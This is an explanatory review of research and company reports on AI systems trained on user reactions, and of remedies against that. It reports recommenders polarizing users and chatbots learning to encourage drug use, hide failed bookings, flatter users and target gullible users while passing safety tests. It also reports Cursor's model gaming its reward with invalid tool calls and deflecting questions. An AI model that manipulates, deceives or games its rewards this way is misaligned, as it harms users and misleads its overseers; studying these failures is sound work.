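*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulated users with political views and scored a recommender on their clicks. The recommender shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the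 chance capped at 75 percent. The rule is mirrored for right-wing users, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule loosely on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

The recommender used Q-learning, this time estimating all future clicks rather than just the next one. Its only input was how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. It learned a strategy with three overlapping phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they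 liked. It followed the same phases with users it had not been trained on.

In the middle phase, the recommender chose the articles that the user was least likely to click on, which makes little sense unless it gains from changing the user. This answers the objection, from the online debate over Russell's argument, that an algorithm might show extreme content just because people click on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting "user tampering" if it would have learned different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

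Whether this strategy gets more clicks depends on how much each right-wing article increases a strong-left user's interest in left-wing ones, a factor the designers chose. If the system has already identified the user as strong-left, showing 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. With a factor of 1.1, showing seven right-wing articles first would raise the total to about 18. With a factor of 1.02, showing even one would lower it. In a session of 30 articles, showing a single right-wing article first raises the total only if the factor is above about 1.026, and this threshold is lower in longer sessions. Q-learning provably approaches the best strategy in simple problems like this, so once the factor is large enough, it would be surprising if the system did not polarize its users.

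Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder recommender, which picks articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has done best. It got about as many clicks as the more sophisticated one. They find this worrying, because the more sophisticated recommender kept learning to polarize users even though a safer strategy was nearly as good. The result could equally mean that deliberate polarization gained few extra clicks. The comparison doesn't show which interpretation is right, because the cruder recommender polarizes users too, though by accident. About three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side.

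### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from 2024 that already had safety training. After each reply, a second language model rated it from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process with the new version.

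| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Encouraging a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To lie, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
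| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown it outside the advice setting. In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained chatbot suggests taking a break, and the patient skips the dose and reports feeling wonderful.

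Only some of this behavior is steering. In the booking setting the chatbot gives users a false belief, and in the advice setting it changes what they do, both of which raise its ratings. But in the emotional support and political settings, users already wanted encouragement or agreement, and the conversation ended after one reply, so the chatbot had nothing to gain from changing them. Williams and colleagues call all of these behaviors "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where slower strategies could have worked, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful than with one or two turns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn quick, harmful ways to win praise, but weak evidence about the gradual change in preferences that worries Russell.

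### Aiming at the susceptible few

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the emotional support test with only 2 percent of users susceptible, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes describing the susceptible users as gullible and the others as independent. It learned to behave well with the majority and harmfully with the 2 percent. The researchers compared its replies to two versions of the same restaurant owner, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. It praised the independent version for facing the problem and offered to help him manage his anger, but told the gullible version to yell more often.

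This is personalization working as designed, since a system gets the most praise by giving each kind of user whatever they reward. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned even faster when the only clue to who was susceptible was an unrelated trait, whether the user's favorite color was red or blue. When it had to rely on subtle hints or on how users replied, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with others.

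Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model discard harmful conversations worked better, but none of the four versions of this filter was consistently best. In the emotional support and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. When the booking tool failed for a user unsure about a festival of subtitled films, the chatbot agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first, a reply that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the tool failed.

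Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed much of the problem. Higher scores are worse:

| | Flattery in answers | Flattery in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Emotional support, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Emotional support, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Emotional support, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
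| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original model, probably because the tests don't include the clues that triggered its harmful behavior. Safety examples made the chatbot look better than before training, but it remained harmful to the users it had trained on. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations like those used in training.

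Williams and colleagues told the rating model how susceptible users would react. The booking tool failed every time, and risky acts consistently led to better ratings. The researchers acknowledge that these features are unrealistic, but argue that the danger remains if even a small minority of real users react this way. The 2 percent test supports this, if the system can recognize those users. A simulation cannot show how many such users exist or how easily a deployed system could identify them.

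### Exploiting the simulator instead of the user

A chatbot that earns higher ratings from a simulated user may have found a real weakness in people, or just a mistake in the simulation. If real transplant patients who took its advice to skip a dose later worried and gave it low ratings, the advice would have earned high ratings only from the simulated user.

Suh and colleagues' writing assistant, which improved with its role-playing simulator but not with people, is probably the clearest measured case of such a gap. More recent work describes simulator errors that a policy could exploit in this way. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulators agree with the assistant's mistakes, so an assistant can win their approval without completing the task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulated customers volunteer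 all the relevant information, put up with errors and never show real frustration. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 15.3 percent of real customers' messages. An agent trained on such customers has little incentive to learn to ask for missing details.

Even simulators trained on real conversations make errors. Phan and colleagues keep MIMESIS fixed while an agent trains with it, so the agent can exploit any remaining error throughout. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead treats the problem as a contest between a search for the policy that scores best on the current simulator and a search for a simulator that such a policy can't exploit.

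The mistake can also be in the model that scores the replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot talked with a simulated patient for up to four replies, and a separate reward model scored each reply. The chatbot learned to ask several questions at once and offer lists of options, as it had when trained on single replies. The reward model gave these habits higher scores whatever the patient said next, so a more realistic patient would not have solved the problem.

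*LOGIGEN* (2026) avoids this by scoring the outcome instead of the conversation. Its agents handle tasks such as bookings for a simulated customer, and a program checks whether the final database matches the correct result. An agent gains nothing by sounding convincing if the result is wrong, although it could still come to depend on an unusually cooperative customer. The method only suits tasks whose results a program can check, which excludes emotional support and most advice.

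Testing the trained policy on real people, or at least on a simulator it wasn't trained on, can help separate these cases. If the gain disappears, the policy was probably exploiting the original simulator or its scorer. If the gain survives, the policy may be steering users or may just be more helpful. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests a test to distinguish these two explanations, which is possible only in simulation. Researchers could train a second policy on simulated users whose preferences and beliefs its outputs cannot change, and check whether it behaves differently from the first.

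A strategy that works only on a faulty simulator can do harm, as can one that wins over real people. A chatbot that learned from such a simulator to encourage drug use would give real people the same advice. If the company then continued training the chatbot on real users' reactions, users who disliked the advice would gradually train the chatbot out of it, whereas a strategy that wins people over would become stronger.

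## What happened when assistants were trained on real users' reactions

Between 2024 and 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor trained products on real users' reactions and published accounts of what happened. Some of these products raised their scores without serving people better, by moving the conversation to a point where people tend to react as wanted, avoiding outputs that could get a bad reaction, or exploiting errors in the model that supplied the score. Most of what is known comes from the companies, which chose what to measure and what to publish. None of them measured whether the training changed users in lasting ways.

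### A predictor of hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained the chatbot to get more hearts. They chose this reaction partly because it was correlated with continued use of the chatbot. New users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher.

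This is weak evidence that hearts indicate long-term satisfaction. People who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and come back more often. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for a reaction this rare. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise in hearts from 0.10 to 0.13 percent would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 percent.

The predictor, called P[Love], is a classifier built from a small language model. It learned from a million of the chatbot's messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Meta selected the examples so that a tenth of them had hearts, about a hundred times the real share. When messages from later conversations were paired, one with a heart and one without, the classifier gave the one with the heart a higher score in 85 percent of pairs.

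Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted reactions in live use. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Across the versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. Nobody had trained these versions directly for hearts, so the result shows that P[Love] can rank versions built for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about a version trained to raise the score, because such training can exploit the classifier's mistakes. P[Love] had some known weaknesses of this kind. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

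### Hearts at the end of a conversation

Meta trained three copies of a larger chatbot with reward models for helpfulness and safety. For two of the copies, it also added P[Love] to the reward, with a different weight for each. It then tested all three on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

| | No P[Love] | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
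| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The aggressive version received about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from less than 1 percent to about 19 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

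The increase in "bye" came from people often giving a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both versions trained with P[Love] learned to close conversations, and they asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without it. In one of the paper's examples, a user returns with a greeting, and the chatbot answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says "Bye!" each time.

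Most of the 28 percent gain in hearts must have come from changes other than the increased use of "bye". If messages with "bye" get twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent adds only about 2 percent to the total. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Farewells that don't contain "bye" would also have helped, as would shorter conversations, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. If a user gives one heart at the end of a conversation, ending it after five messages instead of ten doubles the rate without adding any hearts.

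Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret. In a reward model of this type, a gap of 0.25 is a noticeable but not severe loss. It means that the annotators who supplied the model's training data would prefer the original version's answer about 56 percent of the time.

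In the P[Love] case, the assistant mainly moved the conversation to where a heart was likely. The classifier was not badly wrong about how people would react, since its average score rose by 18 and 33 percent in the two versions and real hearts rose by amounts consistent with this, given the margins of error. The goodbyes to people typing gibberish look more like a classifier error, because probably few of those people responded with a heart.

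### Agreement that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the problem.

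Unlike Meta with hearts, OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward. The same update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, so readers can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation written soon after the rollback, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

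Before the release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

Reporting from outside the company supports part of this account. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

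The sycophancy also resembles moving the conversation to where a good reaction is likely, though ChatGPT moved toward agreement rather than a farewell. The test users did like the update, so OpenAI had not simply misjudged their reactions. ChatGPT need not have changed what anyone wanted, because plenty of people already like to hear that they are right. Similarly, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to endorse extreme political views when its users already held them.

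Some users may have suffered lasting harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These case reports cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed, and they are even weaker evidence about the effect of one reward in one update. Some of the trouble also began before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes a wave of strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, a month before the update, from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

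### Winning with the predictor and losing with users

Meta had a different kind of failure with a chatbot that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024. The aim was engagement, measured by *breadth* (how regularly the average user was active during the test) and *depth* (how much people used the chatbot if they used it at all).

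Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these two predictions only to help rank candidate answers, the best of which became training examples. They did not use them directly in reinforcement learning, where the main reward came from preference models, which predict which of two answers a paid annotator would find more engaging.

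They had several reasons for this caution, all of which concern the way people give feedback:

- People often ignore a clarifying question and put their thumbs-up on the final answer, so a predictor of thumbs-up favors long answers over questions.
- They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of good to bad ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a predictor can do well by recognizing the type of conversation.
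- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than it should.

The second item is the same pattern that taught Meta's other chatbot to say goodbye.

Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The exception was version 12, which left breadth flat (+0.05 percent) and reduced depth by 2.9 percent with real users. On prompts from real users, the preference model chose version 12's answers over the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for most successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it chose them only 43.7 percent of the time.

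This is the clearest of these cases in which a system exploited a predictor's errors. The preference model was easy to exploit because it was inaccurate on new material. One model, trained on comparisons up to November 2024, identified the answer annotators preferred in only 55 percent of the live conversations in the next batch, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After training on that batch too, it reached 67 percent. Reinforcement learning produces new material by design, so it can lead to responses that the preference model ranks hardly better than guessing would.

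A second error was possible because the preference model predicts annotators' opinions rather than users' behavior. Version 12 used far more emojis than earlier versions. Meta then changed its training data and its instructions to annotators, which suggests that annotators had been rewarding emojis that users found tiresome. The published results don't separate this error from the preference model's own error.

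In response, Nie and colleagues decided that a new version should win less than 65 percent of comparisons with the previous one, and ideally about 60 percent. They also treat a large gap between users' prompts and internal ones as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement grew again. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since it comes from a single failure. It also limits only the change from one version to the next, so a series of small changes could still add up to a large one in the wrong direction.

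A further experiment suggests that the reward does not cause every strange habit. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so that emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot tends to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and those messages contained emojis.

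### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta also trained a language model, AdLlama, on reactions to advertisements. It rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways, and the advertiser chooses which versions to run (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). Its reward model learned from pairs of old advertisements that had the same image and target audience but different texts. It learned to predict which text in each pair had received more clicks per view. This worked better than predicting the click rate, because the rewriting task depends on small differences between similar texts.

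Comparing pairs removes much, but perhaps not all, of the confounding in ordinary logs. Meta's delivery system favors texts that are doing well, so two texts with the same target audience may still reach different people.

In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, those with AdLlama got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those with a model trained only to imitate good examples, an increase from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is wide, from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations of their ad texts, probably because they liked its suggestions better.

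Jiang and colleagues report no strange behavior like Meta AI's goodbyes. They had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long, which may have been an early sign that it was exploiting the reward model's errors. AdLlama had little opportunity to go wrong in other ways, because it was trained only once, on past results rather than reactions to its own texts, and an advertiser had to approve each text before it ran. The test counted clicks rather than purchases, which were too rare to give a clear result, so a text could count as a success even if the people who clicked bought nothing.

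### Questions that avoid a penalty

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, much more quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs standard tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline.

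Cursor works at this speed so that nearly all the data come from the version it is training, or one very close to it. The log therefore contains reactions to the kinds of output that the model now produces. Learning from real people also removes the simulator errors that misled Suh and colleagues' writing assistant. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

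In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than whether someone clicks "accept", because people have more time to run into problems with a bad edit and remove it, though edits with unnoticed errors also stay.

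Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. It often has to call a tool during a task, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Suppose, using an invented scoring rule, that an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a question scores 0. If the user would keep the edit with probability 0.4, the edit's expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. This is true even if Composer would write the same edit whatever the user replied. If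 the reply raised the probability to 0.45, the edit's expected score would still be negative, and asking another question would again be better.

Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive never reversed and that, without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. They noticed the change while monitoring how often it edited code, and altered the reward to stop it. With both habits, Composer avoided a measured reaction. It did not need to change the user or mislead a predictor, because it could keep the bad result out of its score.

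The chatbot trained with P[Love] learned the opposite habit, asking fewer questions because they delayed the goodbye. The number of questions an assistant asks is therefore weak evidence of whether it is trying to understand people, and may only reflect how the developers score questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits like these are harder to get away with when real people are using the product, and that each one serves as a bug report. That is plausible when the exploit annoys people or changes a metric that somebody is monitoring. A programmer soon notices an assistant that keeps asking questions and writes no code. But the people in OpenAI's test liked ChatGPT's flattery, and their reactions counted in its favor.

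### How later responses entered the score

Russell's argument applies only if the system's score includes users' later responses. Most of this training seems at first not to meet that condition. P[Love] scores a single message on how likely it is to get a heart, and the reinforcement learning for Meta's characters rewarded one reply at a time. Neither method rewards a message for making the user more likely to return the next day.

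But Meta also judged each version of its characters by how much people used it over seven days. A version that made people want to come back would do better on that test, whatever its training had rewarded. If the Times's account is right, OpenAI gave similar weight to whether users returned. These tests work like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Higher engagement over a week is not evidence of steering, because Meta's characters improved in ways that would bring people back without changing what they want. The share of real users' harmless requests that the chatbot refused fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent. The characters also began to produce images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent compared with a text-only version.

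Meta could have tested for a lasting change by giving both groups the same version at the end of the week and comparing their behavior, much as zdgroff proposed for recommenders. Nie and colleagues report no such follow-up.

Companies may soon include users' later responses in the reward. Han and colleagues suggest training on retention and trust, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it would also directly reward a chatbot for any lasting influence that makes people more satisfied with it later.

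## Ways to learn from responses without rewarding influence

### Scoring only the immediate response

The simplest way to avoid rewarding lasting influence is to give each output credit only for the response it gets right away. In the two-session example, a system scored this way chooses varied content. The remedy depends on harmful influence lowering the immediate reward and raising later rewards.

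Some influence fits that pattern. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes a system that can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. At first Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, against 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it scores 100, against 30. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases in which a change of preferences is permanent. If the changed user gives higher rewards on average, a system that adds up rewards as they arrive will make the change once it plans far enough ahead.

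Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but loses the service some trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore keeps showing it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The timing of the rating matters too. If Bob rates the first exposure after it has converted him, he gives it 100, so even a system that maximizes only that rating will convert him. People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a thumbs-up through flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission.

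Developers can also bring back long-run effects through the way they maintain a system. A model that ignores the future still serves users whom its earlier versions changed, and retraining teaches it to give them more of what changed them. Asking Bob again what he wants would not help, because he now wants conspiracy theories. A company that compares versions over a week, as Meta did with its characters, also favors any influence that improves a version's results within that week. To avoid this, it would have to judge versions only by people's first responses and ignore whether they came back. Context swapping removed the reward for long-run influence only in the simplest tests.

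### Scoring against uninfluenced preferences

Some services need to plan ahead, for example to present the lessons of a course in a sensible order. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this without rewarding changes in what users want. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to manipulate for gain. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The system's score then leaves out any benefit that comes from changing the delicate part:

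score of a = expected total reward if the system shows a, but the user's preferences develop as they would have after a default output

In the two-session example, with varied content as the default, one-sided content would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 instead of 1.4, because the second session is scored using the click rate of someone who has never seen one-sided content. Varied content still scores 1.2, so it would rank higher.

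Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with the path-specific score takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still there whatever the agent does. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. A recommender scored this way would respond to a taste for opera that a user picked up elsewhere, but would gain nothing by creating such a taste or preserving old ones.

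Developers have to choose an assumption about how users' preferences would have changed by default. They can simulate the user under a trusted policy, apply a rule for how such preferences usually change, or assume they stay at their present values. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, and used the path-specific score to decide which networks to copy. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time.

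None of them stopped the drift. Readers in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, so even random articles changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing them the same topics. The method therefore depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that influence is unlikely to do harm when nothing rewards it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face many influences. The weak effects in the YouTube experiments fit that guess. The assumption is probably less safe for a lonely person who talks mainly to one chatbot.

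A more practical objection is that clicks reveal people's original preferences poorly. Suppose the log begins after a user's first one-sided session. The service records a click rate of 0.9 and treats it as the user's original taste, so one-sided content scores higher, at 1.8 to 1.2. Developers could avoid this by learning only from each person's first few responses, but they would have to discard most of the log.

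No experiment can directly measure the path-specific score over more than one step. Nobody can show a person a video and then observe what they would have clicked on if the video had changed everything except their preferences. To estimate the score, developers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

### Simulating a recommender before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also with Russell, build such a simulation from ordinary logs, which record the lists of items people saw and what they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and gives probabilities for the user's next preferences, u. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns preferences into choices:

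P(next choice | next list, history) = Σᵤ P(next choice | u, next list) × P(u | history)

The network trains on people's recorded choices, so nobody has to label anyone's preferences, but the developers have to assume a model of how preferences affect choices. In the paper's model, a user is exponentially more likely to choose an item the more they like it.

Developers can then test a recommender before anyone uses it. Starting from a real user's history, the new recommender picks a list, the model samples a choice, and the program adds both to the history and repeats the process. Developers can use many such runs to forecast how the recommender would change that user's preferences.

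To judge the forecast, the developers compare it with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use two: no change at all, and the change that would follow if the user saw random lists, which they call the natural shift. They take the items a user chose and ask how valuable those items would have been if the user's preferences had followed the safe course. A penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three values:

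value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

A recommender that gives someone a new taste and then caters to it scores well on current preferences but badly on the other two.

The tests used simulated users, because nobody can observe real preferences directly. The users' preferences move toward whatever the users expect to see. With some preferences they also choose less randomly, which allows a recommender to get more engagement. The designers thus built in Russell's premise that some predictable users are more profitable. These were the average totals over a simulated session:

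| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users' tastes toward one small region. By users' original standards, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The one-step recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented this shift in the long-term recommender, but engagement fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably not accept it without outside pressure.

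For those figures, the researchers used the actual rules governing the simulated users, but a company would have only its learned model. When the researchers trained the long-term recommenders on that model, the penalized one still had a much higher true sum than the unpenalized one, 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalized sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value, probably because the unpenalized recommender took users far from anything in the log.

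Real people would be harder to model because their preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the choice model would be partly wrong. In the tests, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage. It also predicted users' choices less accurately, which developers could detect in real data.

The reason for counting the natural shift as safe is less clear. Carroll and colleagues' ideal is how people's tastes would develop if they could see and absorb everything on offer. As a substitute, they use random lists, where at least no recommender selects the items. But random lists still reflect the catalog, so if half of it is conspiracy videos, the natural shift may lead toward conspiracy theories. In the simulation, random lists also changed users, in the opposite direction from the unpenalized recommenders. The natural shift may also be dangerous for someone whose interest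 in gambling is already growing.

The penalty also counts welcome changes, such as a listener's new love of jazz, as departures from safety. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They argue only that a system is less likely to go badly wrong if it stays close to changes that its developers trust, and they expect any list of such changes to be incomplete.

### Making forecasters compete

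A different remedy applies to systems rewarded for accurate predictions. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) considers a decision-maker who asks an expert, possibly an AI system, to predict the outcome of each available action, and then takes the action that looks best. The expert then receives a score for its prediction about that action. Standard scoring rules reward honesty when the action is fixed. But they also give higher scores for more predictable outcomes, so the expert can gain by pushing the decision-maker toward a more predictable action.

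One of Hudson's examples is an intensive care unit. Patients of a certain type have a 90 percent chance of dying, which falls to 20 percent with extra care. Suppose the expert's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0. If the expert is honest, the doctors give extra care, and its expected score is:

0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = −0.72

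If the expert claims that 95 percent would die even with extra care, the doctors withhold it. The score then depends on the expert's honest prediction for patients without extra care:

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47

The death rate rises from 20 to 90 percent, the expert's score improves, and nobody finds out that the claim about extra care was false.

Hudson's remedy is to ask two experts and give each one its own score minus the other's. For each action, the doctors go by whichever of the two predictions is more favorable. The table shows what happens to expert A, first alone and then alongside an honest expert B:

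| A's report | A alone | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Extra care, −0.72 | Extra care, 0 |
| 95% would die with extra care | No extra care, −0.47 | Extra care, −2.75 |
| Only 10% would die without extra care | No extra care, −3.00 | No extra care, −2.54 |

The lie about extra care no longer works, because the doctors follow B's more hopeful prediction and A turns out to be wrong. Even if A could push the doctors toward a more predictable action, the greater certainty would raise B's score as much as A's, so the gain would cancel out.

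Hudson proves that under this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the best action whenever no expert can gain by changing its own report. The proof requires at least two experts, all of whom know the true probabilities, and a decision-maker who keeps to a suitable rule for combining their predictions. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, for example, the predictions can still influence which dish they order. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can have this effect, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

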